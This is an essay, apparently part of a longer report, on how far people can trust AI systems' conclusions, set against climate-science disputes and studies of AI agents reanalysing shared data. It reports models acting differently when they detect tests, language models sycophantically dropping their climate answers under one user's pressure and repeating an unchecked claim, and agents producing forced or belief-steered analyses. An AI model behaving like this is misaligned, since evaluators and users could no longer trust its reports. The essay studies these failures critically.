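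Buijsman, a philosopher at TU Delft, asks what range of cases we should use to measure an AI system's reliability. The choice matters because an average score can hide weak spots, even when conditions stay the same. Suppose a model correctly answers 99% of 900 easy climate questions and 60% of 100 hard ones. Its overall score is about 95%, but a ministry that asks only hard questions will get wrong answers about 40% of the time.

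Shared errors can make several checks little better than one. In the example with 10,000 proposals, a second check raised the share of sound ones from 16% to 78%. If the second check made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share would stay at 16%. But shared errors can help in a chain of reasoning. If all 100 steps depend on one assumption that has a 99% chance of being right, and nothing else can go wrong, the whole chain has a 99% chance of being right.

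Some models also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, so even a large random sample of test results may be a poor guide to how they behave in use.

### Trust without understanding

Users often have to rely on a system's record because nobody can follow every step of a large simulation or neural network. In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing a computer simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that its results are true most of the time. They call this view *computational reliabilism*. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable way of forming beliefs to a reliable espresso machine. A reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Durán has since extended the view to machine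 learning in *Beyond transparency* (2025).

In addition to a good record, Durán and Formanek want tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match the world, agreement between models built in different ways, and expert judgement. To illustrate agreement between models, they describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that divided the population into regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the regional model predicted that 5–10% more of the population would catch the disease.

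One of Durán's examples shows the danger of relying on accuracy alone. In 2016 two researchers trained a neural network to identify criminals from photographs of their faces, and reported that it was about 95% accurate. The network relied on patterns that the training and test photographs had in common. It did not model what leads people to commit crimes, and Durán argues that its accuracy was no reason to trust it. The emulators that reproduced past climate well but simulated cooler land when the ocean warmed are a less troubling example of the same problem.

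Climate science has few past cases in which to test long-range predictions. Durán and Formanek say that trust in climate simulations therefore rests largely on expert knowledge, although they don't want climate scientists to accept weaker tests. Yet they also describe expert knowledge, by itself, as a rather weak reason to trust most simulations. Experts can at least examine the equations in a physics-based model, but they have much less to examine in a neural network trained on past weather.

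The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that some mistakes are serious enough to destroy trust even if they are very rare. The threshold helps to explain why. Suppose one system is wrong in 2% of its answers and each mistake costs $10, for an average of 20 cents per answer. Another is wrong in only 0.1% of its answers, but each mistake costs $10,000, for an average of $10 per answer. The second system is more accurate, but its mistakes cost 50 times as much per answer, on average.

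Durán replies that one terrible mistake doesn't always show that a system is unreliable. It may be a random fault, which is unlikely to recur when someone reruns the program under the same conditions. If it does recur, the flaw is probably systematic, and investigators should ask which ground for trusting the system was missing or mistaken. This is a sensible way to decide whether to keep using a medical scanner, but it helps less before a decision that people can't repeat. Durán accepts that rerunning the program would have been an inadequate response to the loss of Ariane 5, and says the fault lay in how engineers had judged the software reliable.

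Schmidt and Blatt (2026) object in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that computational reliabilism doesn't specify how often a system must be right. They argue that the standard should rise with the moral stakes, and that we should judge the reliability of the person and the machine together. For example, when a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%", a developer who knows the system's limits may treat the label with caution, while a new user may take it as certain. The robot can also map radiation, but its map is designed for solid sources. A police officer who doesn't know that could misread it in a laboratory contaminated by a spill or a gas.

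Some knowledge of how a system works may therefore be necessary. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, argues that a system's internal features are indispensable to its reliability, and that if a system is opaque, its errors are too. Most users can't examine a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. Developers would have to describe to the certifiers the system's main parts, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. The certifiers would also check whether users had enough training to interpret the results.

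A certifier could test an AI system's predictions of energy savings against thousands of real bills, but not its predictions of what would happen if stratospheric aerosol injection suddenly stopped, because nobody has run such a programme.

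## What expert disagreement means for judging an AI's conclusion

When nobody can test an AI system's answer, people often judge it by whether experts agree with it. That gives no clear result if the experts disagree, as they do about parts of climate change. If an AI contradicts nearly all of them, either the AI or the experts could be wrong.

### Why climate experts disagree

Experts can disagree because they use different data, trust different models, hold different values or demand different amounts of proof.

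| Source of disagreement | Climate example | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Two teams using satellites report different rates of warming in the lower atmosphere | Finding out whose corrections are wrong |
| Models | Climate models differ on how much low cloud will thin out as the ocean warms | Better cloud observations and finer simulations |
| Values | Economists choose different discount rates | Moral and political argument |
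| Standards of proof | Some scientists say warming has strengthened hurricanes only once storm records show a clear trend, while others also accept physical reasoning | Giving a probability instead of a yes or no |

AI could help most with disputes over data and models. The two satellite teams, at the University of Alabama in Huntsville and a company called Remote Sensing Systems, start from largely the same measurements. The satellites drift, so the hour at which they pass over each place changes over the years, and each team has to correct for that. Alabama's record shows about 0.15 °C of warming per decade since 1979, and the company's shows about 0.2 °C. An AI agent could go through both sets of corrections line by line.

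Experts sometimes seem to disagree because they are answering different questions. One scientist may say that drought in the western United States hasn't worsened, meaning that rainfall hasn't decreased. Another may say it has, meaning that the soil is drier because hotter air evaporates more water. Both could be right, so an AI system that reports "experts disagree about drought" would mislead its user.

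### Near-unanimity on the cause, a range for the amount

Hardly any climate researchers dispute that people are warming the planet. In a 2021 study, Mark Lynas and colleagues read a random sample of 3,000 peer-reviewed climate papers and found four that were sceptical, which put agreement above 99%. Most of the papers took no position, but agreement was also above 99% among those that did. The IPCC's 2021 report calls human influence on the climate "unequivocal".

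Experts agree much less on *climate sensitivity*, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. The IPCC describes this uncertainty using terms it has defined.

| IPCC term | Probability | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | At least 66% | 2.5–4 °C |
| Very likely | At least 90% | 2–5 °C |
| Virtually certain | At least 99% | Above 1.5 °C |

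The scale also has terms for improbable outcomes, such as "unlikely" (at most 33%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%). When authors can't justify a probability, they instead rate their *confidence* from very low to very high, based on how good and how consistent the evidence is.

The IPCC judges that climate sensitivity is "likely" between 2.5 °C and 4 °C, which allows up to a one-in-three chance that it is outside that range. An AI system that estimates 4.5 °C therefore differs from the majority view, but its answer is one the IPCC considers quite possible. A system that estimates 1 °C would need much stronger evidence, because its answer contradicts a finding the IPCC considers virtually certain.

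A chatbot can also go wrong by confusing the question of whether people are causing warming with the question of how sensitive the climate is. The 99% agreement is on the first question. It doesn't settle whether climate sensitivity is 2.5 °C or 4 °C, and the higher figure means 60% more warming.

### Choosing between two experts

Most people can't judge a dispute about clouds for themselves. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what others say about their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

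Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert can answer every objection and the other can't answer any, the first probably knows more. Goldman adds that a quick, smooth reply is a much weaker sign of expertise, because a well-coached witness can seem better informed than a real expert.

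This kind of evidence is less useful for judging language models, because they can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, whether or not a good one exists. Their manner is also weak evidence. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 models, when their answers were challenged, apologised in a third of their replies but kept their original claim in most of those replies. An AI's argument is more useful when a novice, or someone the novice trusts, can check part of it.

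Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement, because examiners award it once they are satisfied that a student knows the field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are test scores and certificates from independent evaluators, but they are a weaker guide than a degree to abilities that were not tested. A person who passes a doctoral exam in climate physics can almost certainly do simpler work in the field, but a language model can do well on expert questions and still invent its references.

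An expert's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of cancer drug research, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI system has no salary or reputation to protect, but its developer does, and developers often train models to please users. The person who publishes an AI's answer may also have chosen the question and the evidence the AI was given.

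Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is an eclipse that an astronomer predicts for Santa Fe in 2130. Today only an expert can judge the prediction, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day can check it by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't, especially if there were thousands of possible answers and only one was correct.

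Track records are as useful for judging AI as for judging people, which is why weather services can rely on AI forecasts. For people, Goldman also lets us infer that those trained by proven experts are probably competent too. Extending this inference to an AI trained on experts' writing would be risky. The emulators trained on decades of good weather data still simulated cooling over land when the ocean warmed.

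*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that, even with human experts, this approach won't reliably help a doubtful novice reach a better-justified judgement. Goldman himself calls the novice's situation "often daunting".

### Why independent agreement counts for more

The number of experts on each side can mislead if they aren't independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong.

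Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 80% of the time says it is true. The source is four times as likely to say so if the claim is true (80%) as if it is false (20%), so the odds that it is true rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If two more equally reliable and fully independent sources say the same, each multiplies the odds by four again, which brings them to 64:1, a probability of about 98.5%.

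| Three sources agree | Odds that they are right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two always copy the first | 4:1 | 80% |
| Two copy the first half the time and otherwise judge for themselves | 9:1 | 90% |
| All three are independent | 64:1 | 98.5% |

In the middle row, a partial copier agrees with the first source 90% of the time when that source is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, so each copier multiplies the odds that the first source is right by only 1.5. Goldman's general rule is that a second source adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong.

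A smaller independent group can therefore outweigh a larger one. If four sources that all copy one original say yes, and two independent sources say no, the first group gives odds of 4:1 in favour and the second gives 16:1 against. Together, they leave a 20% chance that the answer is yes.

Language models learned about climate change largely from what experts wrote. When a chatbot agrees with the IPCC, it is partly repeating the IPCC, so its agreement adds little evidence. Asking two more chatbots doesn't help much, because they learned from many of the same texts. The philosopher Jan Broersen has argued that training on so much text smooths out extreme views and can make AI more reliable than individual people. DUB's *AI as a climate ally?* includes the reply that training reinforces a bias in the text instead of correcting it. Both can be right, because averaging many sources reduces their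 random errors but not a bias they share.

AI can still add independent evidence by doing new work. Goldman says a second expert's agreement counts if that expert reached the conclusion separately, for example by running another experiment, or examined the first expert's reasons and would have rejected bad ones. So an AI agent that recalculates the warming trend from raw station data adds evidence that a chatbot quoting the published trend does not.

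The same test applies to the human consensus. Thousands of papers count for less than thousands of independent votes, because climate researchers share data, training and models. The case for human-caused warming rests more on separate kinds of evidence than on the number of papers. For example, the carbon building up in the air has the chemical signature of fossil fuels, and the stratosphere has cooled while the air below it has warmed, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both.

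### When equals disagree

Philosophers have also asked what two experts should do when they disagree. They call two people *epistemic peers* if both have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly.

In 2007 David Christensen gave the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right, but one calculates that each person owes $43, and the other $45. Christensen says each should be about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. The same year Adam Elga defended a similar view, often called the *equal weight view*. He argues that if you could favour your own answer just because it was yours, every disagreement would count as evidence that you were the better judge.

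Thomas Kelly replies that splitting the difference leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that an ice shelf will collapse by 2050. One scientist reads it correctly and says 20%, while an equally good colleague misreads it and says 80%. Splitting the difference moves both to 50%, regardless of who reasoned well. In Kelly's later version of the view, the colleague's opinion counts alongside the evidence but doesn't replace it.

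How to weigh conflicting expert conclusions depends largely on whether anyone can recheck them. In 2005 Carl Mears and Frank Wentz of Remote Sensing Systems found that the Alabama team's correction for satellite drift had the wrong sign. The Alabama team accepted this and raised its warming trend by about 0.035 °C a decade. If the teams had averaged their trends instead, half of that error would have remained. But a minister who has to decide tomorrow and can't examine the corrections has good reason to give two equally reliable teams equal weight.

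An AI system and a human expert are rarely equals. The AI may have read far more papers but be worse at noticing a faulty sensor. Giving their conclusions equal weight is a sensible starting point only if their track records on similar questions are about equally good, and for most long-range climate questions neither has much of a track record.

### Letting an AI overrule you

An AI system that is clearly better than you at a subject may be an *epistemic authority*, a source so much better placed to judge that you have reason to defer to it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers two ways to respond. You can let the system's conclusion replace your own reasons, which Lange calls *AI preemptionism*, or you can weigh it as a strong reason alongside your own.

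The main argument for full deference is based on track records. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and you are right on 70%, and your errors are independent. If you always adopt its answer, you will be right 95% of the time. If you overrule it in a quarter of the cases where you disagree, chosen at random, you will be right only 89% of the time.

Counting the AI's conclusion among your reasons needn't lower your accuracy, if you weigh it properly. With these numbers, the AI is right in 89% of your disagreements, so you should still follow it when you disagree. But you should be less sure then than when you agree, because when you agree you are right 98% of the time. To overrule the AI on a particular question, you would need evidence that was more than 95% reliable.

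Lange rejects full deference for AI. An AI with a good record can seem infallible, so users may assume it has already considered everything they know. It doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt, which makes its mistakes harder to spot. And if it gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of that verdict is left with no reasons at all. Lange proposes that people defer by default to an AI that has earned authority, but withhold deference if any of four conditions holds:

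- The question is outside the domain in which people have tested the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- The user has reasons of their own that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

A defender of full deference could accept most of this list. The first three conditions are about whether the AI deserves to be treated as an authority on the question, and nobody proposes full deference to a source that doesn't. The disagreement is over the fourth, which lets users bring in their own views. The best reply to Lange is that people are bad at judging when to do this. They readily believe they know something the AI doesn't, but an AI that has read most of the published research has probably seen it already. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes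 often abandoned it, even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster.

Lange suggests that users give the AI their extra reason and ask it to reassess. This is good advice if the system responds only to evidence, but a sycophantic system will often praise the user's reason whether or not it is a good one.

Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for authority, though some that read medical scans come close. Unless it has proved much more reliable than the IPCC, a language model that disputes the consensus on climate change meets at least the third condition for withholding deference, because the IPCC disagrees with it. Someone then has to examine the model's argument, since withholding deference is not the same as rejecting the answer.

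### The paper that named Grok as its lead author

In March 2025 the journal *Science of Climate Change* published *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025), a review whose first author was Grok 3, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The review concludes that global warming has mainly natural causes and that people's carbon dioxide emissions have had little effect. Supporters promoted it as the first peer-reviewed climate research led by AI, and one blog post about it drew more than a million views. Experts who spoke to AFP warned against assuming such work is neutral just because an AI wrote it, according to Bangkok Post's *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial*.

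The paper's own account of how it was written is the best reason to doubt that Grok reached its conclusion independently. According to the paper, Grok wrote the whole manuscript, but the human co-authors steered it. They pointed out that it had omitted papers by certain researchers, including co-author Willie Soon, and Grok then revised its assessment. They also had to correct many inaccurate references. Revising an assessment after reading new papers can be reasonable, but here people who already held the conclusion chose the papers, so Grok's agreement with them adds very little evidence.

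Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* lists several other problems with the source. The journal accepted the paper 12 days after submission, doesn't appear in several major databases of scientific journals, and says it aims to publish work contradicting the IPCC. Reputable journals don't allow AI systems as authors, because AI systems can't take responsibility for errors. These are good reasons for a novice not to trust the paper, but they don't show that its claims are false.

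A reader can check some of the claims with simple arithmetic. The paper argues that people's emissions hardly matter because they are only 4% of the carbon that enters the air each year. But it also says that people add about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and that the oceans and land absorb about 8 billion tonnes of it. If nature takes out more carbon than it puts in, it can't be the cause of the increase, however large its share of the carbon entering the air.

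The paper also says that people have emitted about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon since 1750. Emitting that much would take 200 years at today's rate, which is close to the highest ever, and emissions were far lower for most of the period. The IPCC's figure is about 2,400 billion tonnes of carbon *dioxide* from 1850 to 2019, which contains about 650 billion tonnes of carbon. The paper's figure seems to be for carbon dioxide, mislabelled as carbon.

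### The US Energy Department's report

A dispute over a US government report is harder for a novice to judge, because both sides include scientists with long publication records. In July 2025 the Energy Department released a report by five authors whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen. *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025) reviews climate science and its implications for the United States. According to the department, its main findings include that warming seems to do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good.

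More than 85 scientists responded within the 30-day comment period with a review of over 400 pages. In the summary of *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, Dessler and Kopp (2025) say the DOE report cites studies selectively and that its statistics are weak or missing. For example, they say it tested climate models on the US Corn Belt, which covers less than 1% of the Earth's surface and where changes in farming have offset some of the warming. Carbon Brief also rated individual claims, and marked one about crops as false because the study behind it was about natural ecosystems.

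The count of 85 to 5 exaggerates the difference in support. Small teams each took responsibility for only their own section of the critics' review, and the critics had organised themselves to respond. The five authors weren't independent of one another either, since Wright had recruited them as a group. Nearly 11% of the report's citations were to its authors' own work, compared with an average of 2.4% in the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science. Curry also disputes official statements of consensus, objecting in *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025) that a statement from the American Meteorological Society's leaders doesn't represent its members.

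Evidence about interests counts against the report. Steven Koonin, who co-wrote it, said it was free from political influence, but E&E News' *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* describes emails showing that political appointees were involved from the start. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had unlawfully set up the group that wrote the report (Bloomberg Government, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026). But an unlawful committee can still make true claims, so a careful reader also has to examine them.

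Some of these are easy to check. The report says there is no obvious acceleration in sea-level rise. Dessler and Kopp reply that the global rate more than doubled between 1992 and 2024, from 0.08 to 0.18 inches a year, and that the report offers no statistical analysis to the contrary. The critics agree with the report that the number of hurricanes reaching the US coast shows no trend, that cold now kills more Americans than heat does, and that extra carbon dioxide by itself can help crops grow. But they say the report left out other facts, including that hurricanes are becoming more intense and bringing more rain.

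The report's authors stand by their work. Koonin told The Japan Times (2025) that the critics' response looked like the kind of discussion the report was meant to start. *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* (2026) explains that another author, Ross McKitrick, hopes to publish a final edition. In February 2026, three of the authors debated Andrew Dessler in Texas. Gavin Schmidt called the event a rehash in *Koonin's Continuing Calumnies* (2026). By Goldman's test, a novice in the audience should have watched for unanswered objections, while allowing for one side having three people to think of replies.

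### A language model changes its mind

The climate working group asked an AI tool to check its draft report for accuracy and bias before the release, according to NationofChange's *Trump EPA abandons climate working group report in endangerment finding repeal* (2026). After the release, a language model judged the report and then withdrew its judgement.

In *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change* (2026), published on Curry's website, the writer Joe Nalven reports asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT and Gemini 3.0 what drives climate change. All three answers matched the consensus. Nalven then gave the models the Energy Department report, a magazine article on "climate realists" and two of Nalven's own essays, and all three switched to the realists' position.

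Claude also wrote a longer text, *The Anthropic Framing of a Climate Realism LLM Design* (2025). It says that Claude had first used the IPCC as its baseline and described the Energy Department report as one viewpoint within climate science, and that this "framing was wrong". The text attributes the change to the user, who had told Claude that its assumptions were "ideological science" and sent it an article. It mentions no new measurement or error in the IPCC's calculations.

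The model repeats the user's easily checked claim that the IPCC's 2013 report rated every catastrophic tipping point as very unlikely, exceptionally unlikely or low-confidence. But that report's table of possible abrupt changes includes the loss of Arctic summer sea ice, and it rates a nearly ice-free September before mid-century as "likely" under high emissions, with medium confidence. The model seems to have repeated the user's summary without checking it.

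Nalven then gave Claude's text to ChatGPT and Gemini, and both immediately adopted its framework. Someone who saw only the results might think three leading models had independently reached the same view, when ChatGPT and Gemini were following Claude, which was following Nalven.

Nalven acknowledges that the models' change of position proves nothing about whether the new position is true. The experiment had no comparison that could have shown more, such as giving the same models the critics' review or a version of the report with its conclusions reversed. If those texts changed the models' answers just as easily, the first change would be no evidence for the new position.

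Nalven also argues that the models' original answer was no better, because they repeat "99% consensus" from their training data without having verified it. That is a fair criticism of the models, but the consensus is common in their training data largely because most published research supports it, and that research rests on measurements that don't depend on the models. So neither of the models' judgements helps us much in assessing the Energy Department report, and people still have to compare it with the evidence.

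### When to take an AI's dissent seriously

How much an AI's dissent should change your mind depends partly on how strong the expert consensus was. This table assumes each dissenting source is right 80% of the time and independent of the experts and of the other sources.

| Chance that the experts are right, before any dissent | After one source dissents | After three dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 66% (the minimum for "likely") | 33% | 3% |
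| 99% | 96% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 94% |

Disagreement from one good independent source is enough to cast serious doubt on a "likely" finding, such as the range for climate sensitivity. A finding that is 99% certain would probably still be right even if three such sources disagreed with it.

An AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often it is right when it disagrees with experts. Suppose experts are right about 990 of 1,000 claims. An AI spots eight of their ten mistakes, but also wrongly disputes 2% of the correct claims, or about 20. It is nearly 98% accurate overall, yet only 8 of its 28 objections are right. Developers should therefore publish how often a system's past disagreements with experts in the same field turned out to be correct. Even this system would be useful if people could easily check its 28 objections, since they would find eight expert errors, but it would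 be dangerous if they accepted the objections without checking.

Dissent is most convincing when people can check it without trusting the AI. When Mears and Wentz found the wrong sign in the Alabama team's satellite correction, the team could check its own calculation, so nobody had to compare the two groups' credentials. An AI that disputes experts' estimates of climate sensitivity should identify the data set, equation or assumption that misled them, and provide code that shows how correcting it changes the result. It should also explain why separate lines of evidence, such as ice-age temperatures and recent warming, all led to the same wrong answer.

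The conclusion also shouldn't depend on who asks. Researchers could give the same question and data to fresh copies of the system, without hinting at the answer they wanted, and then show each copy the best arguments on both sides. If the system disagrees with the experts only after reading one side's papers, its conclusion probably reflects the views of the person who chose them. If it keeps finding the same error whoever asks, that error is worth investigating, although copies of one system still count as a single source.

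A dissenting AI can also make a forecast that differs from the experts'. Suppose it expects the world to warm by only 0.1 °C over the next decade, while the experts expect the current rate of 0.27 °C a decade to continue. The two forecasts would differ by 0.17 °C at the end of the decade. Natural swings of about 0.1 °C from year to year could hide that gap in a single year, but averages over several years would probably show which forecast was closer.

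## What happens when many AI systems analyse the same data

An AI agent that reanalyses the raw data can add independent evidence to a dispute. But a second agent given the same data may reach a different conclusion even if neither makes a mistake, as happens with human researchers.

### When human teams share a dataset

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link, meaning one that would rarely appear by chance, and nine did not. The median estimate was that players with very dark skin had 31% higher odds of a red card, but estimates ranged from 11% lower odds to nearly three times the odds.

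The teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and other teams' ratings of their methods each explained little of this spread. The teams had to choose which other factors to allow for, and between them they used 21 different combinations.

An invented example shows how much one such choice can matter. Suppose defenders get 8 red cards per 1,000 games and forwards get 4, whatever their skin colour. If 75% of dark-skinned players and 50% of light-skinned players are defenders, and the rest are forwards, dark-skinned players will get 7 red cards per 1,000 games and light-skinned players 6. A team that ignores position will report that dark-skinned players get 17% more red cards, while a team that compares players in the same position will report no difference. Both results are correct, but the second comes closer to showing whether referees treat similar players differently.

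The dataset gave each player's club and league only at the time of collection, although many players had moved during their careers. Some teams adjusted for club or league anyway, and others argued that this was a mistake. Ten yes-or-no choices like this allow 1,024 different analyses.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Some teams gave a separate conclusion for each of two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. The teams supported the hypothesis in 23, rejected it in 54 and in 12 judged that the data couldn't test it. The organisers recorded the teams' decisions in detail, but 95.2% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

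Engzell (2023) objects in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the study tested several hypotheses instead of one, because it combined different measures of immigration with six policy areas. If immigration lowers support for unemployment benefits but not for health care, two teams that reach different conclusions can both be right.

### The same experiment with AI agents

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents the football data, data from a trial of AI tools for programmers, and data from American election surveys. They told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which removes much of the ambiguity that Engzell complains about. The agents ran on four language models, and each received one of five instructions. A second AI system then audited each of the 4,946 runs for serious faults, and 67% passed.

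The agents still produced conflicting results. One question was whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Even among the runs that passed the audit, some estimates of this relationship were negative and others positive.

The instructions also changed the conclusions. Between the most sceptical instruction and the one that pushed hardest for confirmation, the share of agents that called the hypothesis "supported" rose by 34 percentage points on the survey data and by 66 on the programming data. The latter instruction was extreme. It told agents to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis and said that the user didn't care how. Simply telling agents to expect the hypothesis to be true or false made only a modest difference.

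| Instruction to the agent | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|
| Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Assume that the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest supporting analysis | 53% |
| The same, and succeed at any cost | 57% |

The audit caught many of the forced analyses, which reduced but did not eliminate the effect of the instructions. A determined user can still rerun the analysis until one passes, which takes 2.3 runs on average if 43% of runs pass.

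Agents can disagree even when their instructions are identical. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, asked six models to analyse records of public appointments in a Canadian province, repeating each set-up ten times for a total of 480 attempts. Most runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few could have led to a different conclusion. The differences arose mainly from how the models prepared the data, such as which files they included and how they handled missing names.

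### Peer review and imitation

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, tested whether peer review makes AI agents' answers converge, as many researchers would expect. They had 150 agents, built on two of Anthropic's Claude models, answer six questions about ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the US stock market. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. An earlier study with 164 human teams took roughly 27 person-years.

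One question was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured it in dollars typically found that it had risen by 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found that it had fallen by 4.6% a year. Both can be right if share prices rose. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the agents' answers.

Each agent then received written reviews from other AI agents and could revise its work. About 42% of the agents changed what they measured, but these agents were no more likely to move towards the middle of the group than away from it, and the spread hardly changed.

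Next, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. Where they converged on one kind of measure, the spread fell by 80–99%, but they seem to have converged mostly by copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the agents had discovered that one measure was better, most of the switching should have been in one direction. Agreement among AI systems that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right.

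### Checking ten published papers

Gao and Xiao concluded that using 150 agents to find out which choices matter was wasteful, because most agents rediscovered the same few choices. They used a small team of agents instead. One reads a published paper and its data and lists the choices its authors could have made. A second decides which options are valid, and which significance test to use, before anyone sees a result. A third runs the combinations, and a fourth checks the code. This is a form of *multiverse analysis*, which runs every defensible version of an analysis to see how far the conclusion depends on the choices made. However, the agents ran only combinations of the choices they judged most important.

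The agents checked ten papers from a leading management journal. They reproduced all ten original results and then ran 1,755 alternative versions. The work cost $553 in total, between $28 and $96 a paper, and a typical paper took about three hours.

| Paper | Versions with an effect in the published direction | Versions that were also statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| D (first outcome) | 99% | 78% |
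| F (main analysis) | 100% | 67% |
| J | 93% | 47% |
| A | 100% | 30% |
| G | 95% | 17% |
| I | 64% | 10% |
| B | 72% | 9% |
| C | 95% | 3% |
| E | 22% | 0% |
| H | 77% | 0% |

For nine of the ten papers, most versions found an effect in the same direction as the paper did. Most versions also found the effect statistically significant for only two of these, and each of those two papers had a second result that far fewer versions supported. Five papers said that a particular choice or check didn't threaten their findings, but their own data showed that it did.

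A low percentage doesn't mean that a paper is wrong. Paper C studied a policy that applied to whole areas, but calculated its uncertainty as if smaller units were independent. A thousand firms in 20 areas give much less information about an area-wide policy than a thousand separate trials would. After the agents corrected for this, the estimated effect was about as large as before, but there was too little data to rule out chance.

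A high percentage can also mislead. Nearly half the versions of Paper J supported its conclusion, but all but one of those also found an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it. The ten papers weren't a random sample, so the table is weak evidence of how many published findings are fragile.

### Agents with opposite beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including whether coffee is good for health and whether social media harms teenagers. Each agent read an instruction to analyse the data rigorously and a short paragraph stating its belief. Nobody told it to look for a particular result. Each agent then fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

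On all four questions, the agents' conclusions leaned towards their beliefs. In the first round the two sides got nearly the same results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. For instance, two agents working on immigration found nearly identical negative effects. The agent that opposed immigration took this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the agent that favoured it attributed the effects to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

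Miao and colleagues then scrambled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection with people's views on welfare. The two sides still reported opposite effects, although the gap was smaller. Because there was no true effect to find, the difference must have come from the agents' choices.

The agents' beliefs affected their results more in this study than in Bertran and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that each agent in this study had to fit 100 models and pick one, which gave its belief many chances to influence the result.

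An AI reviewer from a different developer passed 86% of the 160 reports. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed 40 of them, and a majority of reviewers passed 78% of those. They judged summaries like those in a published paper, which showed the chosen analysis but not the 99 others.

The paper also reports that the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers who favoured and opposed immigration. That comparison is shaky. The human gap comes from *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), a reanalysis of the immigration study. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl) found that the gap depends on a coding error that in effect left out 80 results from four teams, all of which contradicted the pattern. The evidence that beliefs steered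 the analysis is therefore stronger for the AI agents than for these researchers.

### Picking one result or publishing them all

Cheap analysis makes it easy for a sponsor to pick the result it wants. Suppose a neutral instruction produces an analysis that favours the sponsor one time in ten. After 22 runs, the sponsor would have a 90% chance of at least one favourable result. Each of Miao and colleagues' runs cost about $1.68, so 22 would cost about $37. The sponsor could then publish one sound analysis with working code and leave out the other 21.

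Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data. Published prompts would reveal an instruction to succeed by any means, but they wouldn't expose this sponsor, who used a neutral prompt every time. Someone could catch the sponsor only by seeing a record of all 22 runs or by repeating the analysis independently.

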